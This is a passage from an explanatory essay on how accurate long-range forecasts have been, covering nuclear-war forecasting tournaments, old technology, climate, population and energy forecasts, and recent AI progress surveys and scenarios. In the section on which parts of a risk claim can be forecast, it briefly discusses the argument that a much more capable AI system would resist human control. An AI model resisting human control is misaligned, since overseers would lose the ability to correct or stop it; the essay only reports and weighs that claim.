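| Years ahead | Specialists | Compounded | Generalists | Compounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | | 13% | |
| 25 | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
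| 50 | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The specialists' averages rise roughly as the formula implies, while the generalists' rise too slowly. The comparison is rough because the generalists disagreed widely with one another. When some people say zero and others say 30 percent, compounding each person's risk and then averaging gives a much lower figure than compounding the average. So the generalists may have been more consistent than the last column suggests.

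No nuclear war occurred. Across the 10- and 25-year questions, the specialists' average Brier score was 0.01 and the generalists' was 0.06 (lower is more accurate). On the 25-year question alone, a gap of that size could have arisen by chance.

Tetlock and colleagues also calculated what the scores would have been if there had been a nuclear war. If it had happened before 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the generalists 0.73. If it had happened between 2007 and 2022, the scores would have been 0.40 and 0.37. The specialists would have scored worse in both cases because they had given war a lower probability. Under this scoring rule, forecasters who give a disaster a lower probability always score better if it doesn't happen and worse if it does.

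The 25 years without a nuclear war are also very weak evidence about which group was right. The specialists' average forecast implied a 0.89 probability of that outcome, and the generalists' implied 0.82. By the odds method that Goldman uses for expert testimony, anyone who began undecided between the two forecasts should now favour the specialists' by the ratio of these probabilities, 1.09 to 1. At that rate, it would take about 700 years without a nuclear war to favour the specialists' forecast by 10 to 1. The real risk may have been higher than either group thought. If it had been 5 percent a year, the world would still have had a 28 percent chance of reaching 2022 without a nuclear war.

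People's forecasts of nuclear war depended heavily on their views of deterrence, the idea that fear of retaliation stops states from attacking. Those who saw deterrence as fragile gave higher probabilities at every horizon, with correlations from 0.55 at ten years to 0.77 at a hundred. They also counted more occasions in the Cold War when the superpowers had nearly fought. Those who trusted deterrence scored better, but a single outcome can't settle which view is right, because both allow that war would probably not occur in any given 25 years.

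The proliferation forecasts differed because the specialists had to pick out a few countries from a long list, so they couldn't have done well by being equally calm or alarmed about all of them. A question about one worldwide disaster has no such set of cases to tell apart. A specialist's good record on related, more frequent events is therefore better evidence of skill than any number of years without the disaster.

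For extreme risks, Tetlock and his colleagues recommend the logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes misplaced certainty. If there had been an early nuclear war, the specialists would have scored 3.21 and the generalists 2.63, where lower is again better. The threat of such a penalty might make forecasters more careful about saying "almost impossible". But without a war, the specialists scored better, with 0.09 to the generalists' 0.21, so the logarithmic score can't show who judged the risk correctly either.

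### Projecting the scores to 50 and 100 years

Specialists and generalists gave nearly the same forecasts for nuclear war. Specialists put the probability at 29 percent for 2047 and 40 percent for 2097, and generalists put it at 30 and 42 percent. Even if specialists forecast better at 5, 10 and 25 years, trusting them more on the rest of the century would barely change the estimate for nuclear war.

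Tetlock and colleagues went further and projected accuracy itself, by fitting a curve to the scores on nuclear weapons and borders:

error after t years = 1 / (1 + (t/α)^(−β)).

The error starts at zero, since everybody knows the present, and climbs towards 1. α is the number of years it takes to reach one half, and β sets how steeply it climbs. Answering 50 percent to every question would score 0.25. On this projection, the proliferation specialists' error would still be well below that after a hundred years, while the error of forecasts about borders would reach it just after 50.

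Always answering 50 percent is a very low standard to beat on slow-moving subjects. At 25 years, "no change" scored 0.12 on nuclear weapons and 0.23 on borders, and a forecaster who knew only how often such changes occur would score 0.25 or better, whatever the frequency. The projection would have to beat rules like these to show that specialists had something to offer on the next century, but nobody knows how often nuclear weapons will spread or borders will move by 2097.

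The curve is also fitted to scores at only three horizons, nearly all from one period of history, and then extended to four times the longest of them. This assumes that whatever made proliferation predictable after 1988 will continue to do so. A war, a new way of making weapons-grade uranium or the collapse of an alliance could end that predictability, and specialists' forecasts might suffer most, because specialists learned the old pattern best. Tetlock and his colleagues raise this possibility and call for a theory of what makes a subject predictable to support any such projection. Curves fitted to the years before 2023 would look the same whether or not a nuclear war had broken out that year.

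## Old long-range forecasts in technology, energy, population and climate

Tetlock waited 25 years for the results of his longest-range questions. Researchers can get results sooner by grading forecasts that other people made decades ago, and several have tried. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed these attempts in 2019, in the Open Philanthropy essay where he also questioned how fast Tetlock's experts lost accuracy. He concluded that we can learn surprisingly little from old forecasts, mainly because few forecasters put them in a form that anyone could score.

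### Why old forecasts are hard to grade

In 1964, forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. They didn't say how many days ahead the forecasts had to reach or how often they had to be right, so a grader can defend almost any verdict. Precisely worded predictions can also be hard to grade. In 1980, forecasters predicted that 400 cities would have passed a million people by 2000, but the graders had to decide what counts as a city and could find population figures only for years other than 2000.

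Old forecasts also rarely come with probabilities, without which their calibration can't be checked. Few come with a baseline either, so a grader can't easily tell hard forecasts from easy ones. Muehlhauser doubts that the forecasters had much reason to be accurate, since in many cases nobody seems to have planned to check the results.

Even if a researcher avoids cherry-picking by grading every forecast in a set of documents, somebody still has to choose the documents, and famous reports are easier to find than forgotten ones. For a study he commissioned, Muehlhauser looked for reports that had taken serious effort and were meant for demanding readers, such as national governments. The results may therefore make long-range forecasting as a whole look more accurate than it is.

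### Four graded collections

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought "very likely" by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had the list judged by eight experts, who rated about 45 of the forecasts as correct. "Pervasive business use of computers" was among the best forecasts, and human hibernation for months or years was among the worst.

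In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), Muehlhauser worked out how confident Kahn and Wiener had been in their forecasts. They described a second list of "less likely" innovations as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means probabilities from about 17 to 83 percent. They must therefore have considered the hundred innovations on the main list more likely than that. If they gave each one 90 percent, their Brier score was 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50 percent. Someone who said that none of the hundred would happen would also have scored 0.45. But Kahn and Wiener also wrote that their book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future.

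Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, applied a stricter rule to about 300 forecasts. A forecast succeeded if the event happened and the predicted date was off by no more than 30 percent of the forecast's horizon, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years early or late. Nearly 40 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of longer ones did. Forecasts based on numbers did better than those based on opinion. Events predicted by experts came true most often, but quantitative methods were better at predicting the timing. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), a larger study by the same group checked 1,055 forecasts and again found that numerical trends and short horizons gave the best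 results.

Carie Mullins, one of the group, then carried out the study that Muehlhauser had commissioned. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) graded 435 forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents, under the same 30 percent rule. About 35 percent succeeded, and this time the rate was similar at every horizon, at 34 percent for ten years, 33 percent for 11 to 20 years, and 36 percent for longer forecasts. But the rule allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a thirty-year one, so errors could grow in proportion to the horizon without lowering the success rate.

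Mullins's data don't show that expert opinion beats an uninformed guess, although one of Mullins's main findings is that every method does. Expert forecasts succeeded 17 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 21 percent for a random guess. Mullins tested whether each method was significantly *worse* than guessing, found that none was, and concluded that all were better. The test included only 58 expert forecasts, so chance could easily explain why they did worse than guessing.

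The 17 percent is also weak evidence against experts. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and half of the successful forecasts from quantitative trends came from a single NASA document. The comparison is therefore partly between those two documents and their subjects. The earlier finding about "whether" and "when" did not hold up. About a third of the events predicted by expert opinion had happened at all, against two thirds of those predicted from quantitative trends.

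Kott and Perconti (2018) report the most encouraging result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They collected 81 predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, some from a novel, and had ten senior US Army scientists grade them. The average score was 0.76 out of 1. A prediction received full marks if a tested system existed anywhere in the developed world, even if no army had adopted it.

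### How the rules change the score

| Forecasts | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations | Judges thought it a good prediction that had come true | 45% |
| Technology, more than ten years ahead | Event close to the predicted date | 14% |
| Six subjects, ten or more years ahead | Event close to the predicted date | 35% |
| Military technology for 2020 | Working system exists by 2020 | 76% (average marks) |

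Much of the variation in this table's scores comes from differences in the scoring rules. If a technology arrived fifteen years earlier than predicted, the forecast counts as a failure under the date rule but a success under the Army's. Kott and Perconti also show that the score for a single set of forecasts can be 76 percent by average marks, 81 percent if half-true predictions count as correct, or 89 percent if a prediction only had to point to a field where research is advancing and still funded. The last standard would count a prediction of commercial fusion power by 1980 as a success, because fusion research is still advancing and funded.

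They left out predictions that were too vague to grade and removed the caveats from the rest, so that "possible, if research goes well" became "will be available". This grades forecasters harshly and discards the only sign of how confident they were. They also did not count important technologies that nobody had predicted, an omission they call perhaps a far more profound limitation. Their list includes contradictory predictions. One forecaster said that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms, while two others said that aircraft would carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft. Such pairs pull the average towards one half whatever happens, which may partly explain why predictions about weapons fired at visible targets scored only 0.50.

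The date rule has odd effects too. A 1978 forecast put the share of working-age Canadian women registered as employed in 1990 at 55.2 percent. The true figure was 58.5 percent. Mullins marked the forecast wrong because the rate had already reached 55 percent in 1985, too early for the rule. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 would pass. The level in 2000 was about 370, but it reached 380 around five years later, and the rule allows an error of more than eight years. Muehlhauser also objects that the study compares forecasts with randomly guessed dates even when there is no date to guess, as with the forecast that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000.

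Forecasts about computing did better than others under all three sets of rules that compared kinds of technology. About 80 percent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communications came true, but fewer than half of their forecasts in other fields did. Military forecasts about information technology averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65. Fye and colleagues found computers and robots easier to forecast than other technologies but could not say why. Albright suggests that the power and cost of computers were already following steady trends by 1967. AI depends on those trends, but forecasts of AI itself have a much more mixed record.

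### Warming projections and the physics behind them

Climate science has the best long-range record of any field discussed here. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Zeke Hausfather and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with the warming that followed, and found that ten were consistent with it.

A temperature projection combines two forecasts. One is about how much people will change the atmosphere, which depends on economies and governments. The other is about how strongly the climate will react, which is physics. To test the second alone, Hausfather and his colleagues calculated a response for each model and for the real world:

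response = F × ΔT / ΔF

Here ΔT is the change in temperature and ΔF the change in "forcing", the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate system. F is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, about 3.7 watts per square metre. Suppose a model projected 0.9°C of warming from 1.85 watts of extra forcing, and the world then warmed by 0.6°C with 1.2 watts. The projected warming was 50 percent too high. But the model's warming per doubling of carbon dioxide was 1.8°C, close to the 1.85°C implied by the observations, so the physics was nearly right and the error came from overestimating pollution. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

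The middle scenario in James Hansen's well-known 1988 climate projection overestimated later warming by about half, largely because he expected emissions of methane and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, to grow much faster than they did. Governments had signed a treaty to limit CFCs in 1987 and later tightened it. Hansen knew more about how the gases would affect the climate than about how governments would act.

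This is close to the test that Hanson proposed for "if" forecasts. Cochrane's defence of firm principles is sound in this case, where the principles rest on physics that people had tested for other reasons.

The 17 projections may not count as 17 independent successes, because they all describe one planet on one warming trend. Recent models could have done well by simply continuing that trend, but the earliest could not, because global temperatures had been flat or falling slightly for about thirty years before the early 1970s. Predicting no change or extrapolating from those years would have missed the warming that followed. Well-tested theory can therefore support a forecast of something that recent experience gives no sign of. This is an important exception to any rule that only a record of similar events can justify a long-range warning.

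Despite the field's good record, only 4 of 15 forecasts from the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, published in 1990, succeeded under Mullins's date rule. (The study prints this as 6.7 percent, but 4 of 15 is 26.7 percent.) Fifteen forecasts are too few to conclude much from, and a rule about dates suits inventions better than gradual change.

### Population and its momentum

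In 1958 the United Nations projected a world population of 6.28 billion in 2000, about 3 percent above the actual figure of about 6.1 billion. A 1980 forecast that the population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000 was about 4 percent too high. It overestimated the growth itself by about 12 percent, which is a fairer measure because the starting population was already known. The forecast was still useful for planning food supplies.

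Demographers have an advantage over political forecasters because most of the people who will be alive in twenty years have already been born, as have nearly all the women who will have children in that time. Death rates usually change slowly, and births in any one year are few compared with the whole population. The advantage shrinks over longer horizons because more of the forecast population depends on future decisions about having children. For instance, demographers repeatedly expected South Korea's very low birth rate to recover, but it kept falling. Forecasts of world population look better than forecasts for single countries because the errors partly cancel out.

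In Mullins's collection, 41 percent of population forecasts succeeded, compared with 37 percent of technology forecasts, a difference that chance could explain. Many of the population forecasts concerned the growth of cities and rural areas, which depends on where people choose to live. Economic forecasts did clearly worse, with 18 percent succeeding.

Long-range forecasters have done especially badly when social customs changed. EUISS's *What we got wrong* claims that no futurist foresaw how many women would take paid work, and suggests that this was perhaps partly because most futurists were men. Several futurists saw divorce rising in the 1960s and predicted the end of marriage. Marriage rates fell by half but have been stable since the 1990s.

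### Energy use and the cost of renewables

Energy forecasters have missed by wide margins, even though they work with physical quantities and good statistics. A 1967 forecast put installed power in the European Economic Community at 370,000 megawatts in 2000, a hundred times the 1970 level. The figures only make sense if they refer to nuclear power, and the Community's six members in 1967 had about a quarter of the predicted nuclear capacity in 2000. According to a 2002 review cited by New Space Economy, American forecasters between 1950 and 1980 underestimated surprises that their models left out, such as how much more efficiently people would use energy after the oil embargoes of the 1970s.

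With renewable energy, specialists were too gloomy about the technology they worked on. Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, took experts' earlier estimates of what energy technologies would cost and compared them with actual costs in 2019. They also calculated what simple statistical models would have predicted from the data available at the time. One of these models uses Wright's law, which says that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles:

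cost = C₀ × (X / X₀)^(−b)

C₀ is today's cost, X₀ is total production so far, and X is total production at the later date. If each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20 percent, *b* is about 0.32, and ten doublings reduce the cost to 11 percent of its starting level.

The models did better than the experts. The experts gave ranges meant to contain the true cost 90 percent of the time, but the actual cost fell outside their ranges much more often than outside the models'. Both methods overestimated costs in almost every case. Meng and her colleagues think government policies and changes in the market sped up progress in ways that past data did not show. The comparison covers at most ten years, so it is weak evidence about which method would do better over thirty.

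Using Wright's law to forecast the cost of solar panels also requires forecasting how many panels the world will make. That is the hardest part, and it depended on subsidies in Germany and industrial policy in China. As with Hansen's projection, the relationship was more stable than the human decisions that determined its inputs.

### Which parts of a risk claim can be forecast

Forecasters have done best when physical law or slow population turnover fixes most of the outcome and later choices can't change it much. This explanation fits Treisman's idea of causal regularity and has the same weakness, which is that it was devised after the results were known. Stable measurement also matters. Thermometers and censuses give comparable figures over many decades, whereas Mullins had to grade forecasts about Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union, which no longer exist, and about Gross National Product,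 which has gone out of use.

Most warnings about catastrophe have some parts that resemble climate physics and others that resemble politics. For example, someone might warn that a nuclear war will cause a famine. Physicists can calculate blast and radiation from tests and theory. They can also estimate how much a given amount of smoke would cool the planet, though it is less certain how much smoke burning cities would produce. Whether anyone will start the war is a political question, and skill with atmospheric models doesn't help answer it.

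An epidemiologist who knows how infectious a virus is and how often people meet can calculate the early spread of a pandemic quite well. Later spread is harder to predict because it depends on when people become frightened and stay home, and when they tire of staying home. Predicting whether somebody will release an engineered virus is harder still, because that depends on the hidden intentions of a few people.

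The growth in computing power is the part of the AI argument most like the energy record, because its costs and quantities have followed measurable trends. Like Wright's law, these trends depend on how much companies keep spending. The claim that a much more capable system would resist human control is about a mechanism. In form, it resembles the early warming projections, which also predicted something without a recent precedent. But climate scientists could rely on laboratory measurements, dating back to the nineteenth century, of how carbon dioxide absorbs heat. AI researchers have experiments on present systems but no equally well-tested law for extending the results to much more capable ones. Whether companies would release such a system and whether governments would let them are political questions.

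The overall probability can't be known much more precisely than its least certain part. If scientists know the chance of famine after a nuclear war to within a factor of 1.2, but the chance of war only to within a factor of ten, then the chance of a war that causes famine is uncertain by a factor of up to twelve. Specialists may therefore deserve very little trust on the overall probability even if they deserve a great deal on one part of it.

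Such warnings are also hard to grade in hindsight because people may act on them. Vanston argues in *Better Forecasts* that the best forecasts often never come true because decision makers prevent the predicted outcome. A grader who looked only at outcomes would mark those warnings as failures. But someone whose alarm was baseless can also claim that action prevented the disaster, so a forecaster who wants to make that claim should say beforehand what would happen if nobody acted. Climate modellers do this by publishing separate projections for different levels of emissions. Hinton could likewise give one probability of catastrophe if the world adopts his safety rule and another if it doesn't.

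## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Forecasters can't infer what AI systems will be able to do from the growth of computing power alone, so they have had to estimate it separately. Some early estimates were badly wrong. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, expected machines to be able to do any human work within twenty years. Like Hinton's remark about radiologists, that is only one failed forecast. Since 2021, though, several groups have collected numerical forecasts about AI with specific dates, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the accuracy of specialists and generalists.

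### The 2022 tournament

The broadest comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran the tournament with 80 domain experts, 89 superforecasters and 172 questions (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The questions included ones on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, with horizons from a couple of years to 2100.

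In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report on a forecasting tournament in which participants explained their forecasts, argued with each other and revised, in four stages over four months. The organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy. Because forecasts for 2100 couldn't be checked in time to reward anyone, they also scored participants on how well they predicted each other's answers to long-range questions. Specialists were more pessimistic than the other participants, above all about AI, and neither group changed the other's views much.

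By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-range questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that chance could easily explain. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, and a typical member of that sample would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of the tournament. This supports Caplan's view that laypeople forecast much worse than experts, at least on technical subjects.

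Individual participants were still less accurate than a rule that predicted no change and a rule that continued the current trend, much as Tetlock's experts had been. Many of the questions suited these rules because they asked about unlikely events that didn't happen or about quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

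### Specialists expected more from AI, and from everything else

The groups tied overall but differed on AI. Four of the settled questions concerned AI systems' scores on standard tests, known as benchmarks, or their results in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
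|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were surprised, the superforecasters more so. The experts gave the four outcomes probabilities 2.2 to 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. Under Goldman's odds method, multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. But this assumes that the outcomes are independent, and they probably share a cause, since language models improved faster than people expected and so did well on all these tests. If so, the four results are closer to one result, worth perhaps 3 to 1, which is modest evidence for the experts' view.

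The experts' more accurate forecasts of AI progress may not be evidence that they knew more about AI. They also expected faster progress in climate technology than superforecasters did, and there their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. People who work on a technology may simply expect more of it than outsiders do, which would have made the experts' 2022 forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for hydrogen.

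An earlier experiment suggests that the AI specialists did have useful knowledge, or at least learned faster. From 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had machine learning researchers and superforecasters predict benchmark scores. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both groups' forecasts were much too low on tests such as MATH. By the second year the researchers had improved their calibration, while the superforecasters were still underestimating progress. This is surprising, because superforecasters usually owe much of their accuracy to good updating. They may have adjusted more slowly because they start from how often things have happened before, which works well in politics but badly when a technology suddenly speeds up.

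### Forecasts that events overtook

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to make forecasts about AI roughly once a month. The panel began with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. The institute also asks superforecasters and the public the same questions.

Some of the panel's forecasts were soon out of date. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 percent of the hardest problems on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent after the survey closed. Details in a reader's comment on the institute's post make the jump look smaller. The set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2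 solved five. The four leading models before it had each solved just one, but not all the same one, so together they had already solved three different problems.

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the length of software task that AI systems would be able to complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates this length by the time a skilled person would need for the task. The record stood at 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). While the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

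The cases in which the panel looks slow are a biased sample because they were settled early. If someone forecasts a record of 3.4 hours by December, a fast advance can show in May that the forecast was too low, but no one can know that it was too high until December. The XPT's Olympiad question was similar, because people had forecast a date and an early gold medal settled it early. A tally taken before the deadlines will therefore overrepresent forecasts that were too slow. This bias doesn't explain away the results on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, but it is a reason to wait before concluding that LEAP's experts are too slow in general.

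Superforecasters' expectations about AI have moved closer to those of experts. The institute asked people in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which closed about half the gap. On METR's measure, the superforecasters, who were the more cautious group about AI in the XPT, now expect faster progress than the experts. They expect a system to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts do.

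The experts also disagree with one another. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the rest. They also found that the great majority of forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting. A claim about what "AI experts expect" can therefore mean quite different things, depending on whether it refers to professors and economists or to the heads of AI companies.

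### How much depends on the question

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, which has asked published AI researchers about the future of their field since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) first reported the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers. AI Impacts asked them when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers and, in a separate question, when machines will be able to take over every occupation completely. The table shows the year by which the researchers' combined forecast gives each a 50 percent chance of happening.

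| Survey taken | Participants | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. The dates in the last column should therefore be no later than the others, but in 2024 they were 56 years later. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the researchers behind the survey are not sure why, though the differing definitions probably contribute. Someone who hears "occupation" may picture a plumber or a nurse, or think about when employers would actually hand over the job. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers to both questions and gets 2073. A journalist could truthfully attribute any of these dates to AI researchers.

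The researchers' sensitivity to wording weakens their authority more than any single missed forecast does. Someone with a settled view of when machines will replace human labour would give nearly the same date however the question was worded, so people whose answers move by half a century probably didn't have a date in mind beforehand.

Nobody can tell yet whether these dates are right, but the way they have changed is informative. The date for "every task" was 2061 in the 2016 survey and moved 19 years earlier over eight years of surveys, with the largest shift between 2022 and 2023. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) cites a principle of Bayesian reasoning that people who already use all their evidence shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise next. Three revisions in the same direction don't prove that the researchers broke this rule, since progress may have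 surprised them three times, but they fit the pattern of panels whose forecasts were too slow. By contrast, prominent individual forecasters' dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as people across most intellectual work, moved earlier in 2023 and 2024, mostly later in 2025, and earlier again in 2026.

Survey results also depend on who responds. AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses to take the 2024 round of its survey, and about 10 percent replied. It drew the addresses from leading conferences and a journal, where the biggest AI companies now publish less, so their staff are probably underrepresented. The answers were also over 18 months old when the results came out in September 2026.

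Surveys about AGI are also hard to compare because the term has no fixed meaning. In October 2026, 22 percent of 103 AI researchers polled by the news site Cybernews thought that AGI already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). That spring, the median forecast among LEAP experts was 2050. Cybernews defined AGI as matching a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, while LEAP required a system that beats nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

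The 2050 figure is easy to misread because it assumes that AGI will exist before 2100. Panellists gave that an 80 percent chance, so their median answers imply only half of that, or about a 40 percent chance, by 2050.

The Forecasting Research Institute misread one of its own survey questions. It announced that experts saw a 23 percent chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI would outperform any human software engineer and compress years of research into days or weeks. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticised the question's wording and how the institute presented the answers. The question asked panellists to predict how the panel would later classify the state of AI, so the answers were expected shares of votes, not probabilities. A panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23 percent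 of colleagues to call it rapid, would have answered 23 percent. The institute corrected its report, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

### A scenario that ran ahead of events

If most panels expected progress to be slower than it was, the people who had warned of rapid progress might seem to deserve the authority. The most detailed forecast from that side is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over programming, then AI research, and reach superintelligence, far beyond human ability, during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely year, although their median dates were somewhat later.

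Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, was already known for a 2021 blog post predicting the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes the post as almost entirely right. The mistakes it lists include predicting that American limits on chip exports to China and an AI victory at the board game Diplomacy would come later than they did, and predicting a wave of AI propaganda that never came. Scott Alexander, who wrote this assessment, also co-wrote *AI 2027*. One successful forecast also proves little, as does Simon's one failed forecast.

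In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 from its AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on measurable quantities at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The actual best score rose to only 74.5 percent, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue slightly beat the prediction. Growth in computing power was mostly on pace, as the record of older technology forecasts would suggest.

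The 65 percent depends on how the team averaged. Counting each of the 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, but seven of them were about computing, and the team didn't want those to dominate. By August 2026, the team judged that progress was moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

Then, in November, the team announced that AI progress was ahead of the scenario on the measure they care about most, how much AI speeds up AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. The team take this to mean that AI had multiplied the pace by 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even the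 most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a figure by November. They now expect an AI system that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

This claim has much less evidence behind it than the grading of 2025. It concerns one company, and nobody can observe the rate of AI progress directly. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a true rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration (on a compounding scale), a doubled rate implies a speedup from AI of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. The ends of METR's range give 1.2 and 2.4. At the low end, actual progress might still be behind the scenario.

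If the estimate is right, the same small group overestimated the pace of AI progress for 2025 and underestimated it for late 2026. Its members publish numerical forecasts, grade them and change their minds, which few people in this debate do. But a government that had planned around their dates would have had to redo its plans several times in eighteen months.

Huang's complaint that fears about AI rest on predictions with a poor record is therefore partly right. That record is poor, but many of the forecasts underestimated progress. The record doesn't show that AI will develop slowly, or that the dates given by people who warn of a very rapid takeoff are reliable. Specialists' forecasts of AI progress over the next year or two deserve some weight, probably a little more than those of superforecasters who don't follow the field. The evidence for favouring specialists comes from a handful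 of benchmarks, and the superforecasters are already adjusting their forecasts.

### Test scores and harm

The forecasts discussed so far concern how capable AI systems become. Hinton and Christiano warn about what such systems might do to people, and someone who forecasts capabilities well may still be poor at forecasting consequences. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* offers a rare chance to compare the two kinds of forecast. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, answered a survey about the end of that year. A range in the starting column means that OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score around the time of the survey.

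| Question | Starting level | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research problems (RE-Bench) | 0.60–0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing faults in software (SWE-bench Verified) | 55–72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2–24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
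| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on most of the tests. They could extrapolate from recent scores and had to forecast only a year ahead, which was easier than the XPT's task. They did much worse on revenue, which they underestimated by almost half, and on public concern, which they overestimated about threefold. People who expected machines to surpass humans at every task before 2030 were no more accurate overall than those who expected it later.

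Benchmarks also test AI systems under simpler conditions than those in which harm happens. RE-Bench problems have clear goals and quick feedback, and a system does few things at once. Real AI research involves millions of lines of code and decisions about what is worth trying. A system can therefore beat human experts on the benchmark, as the best one did in 2025, without being able to replace them at work.

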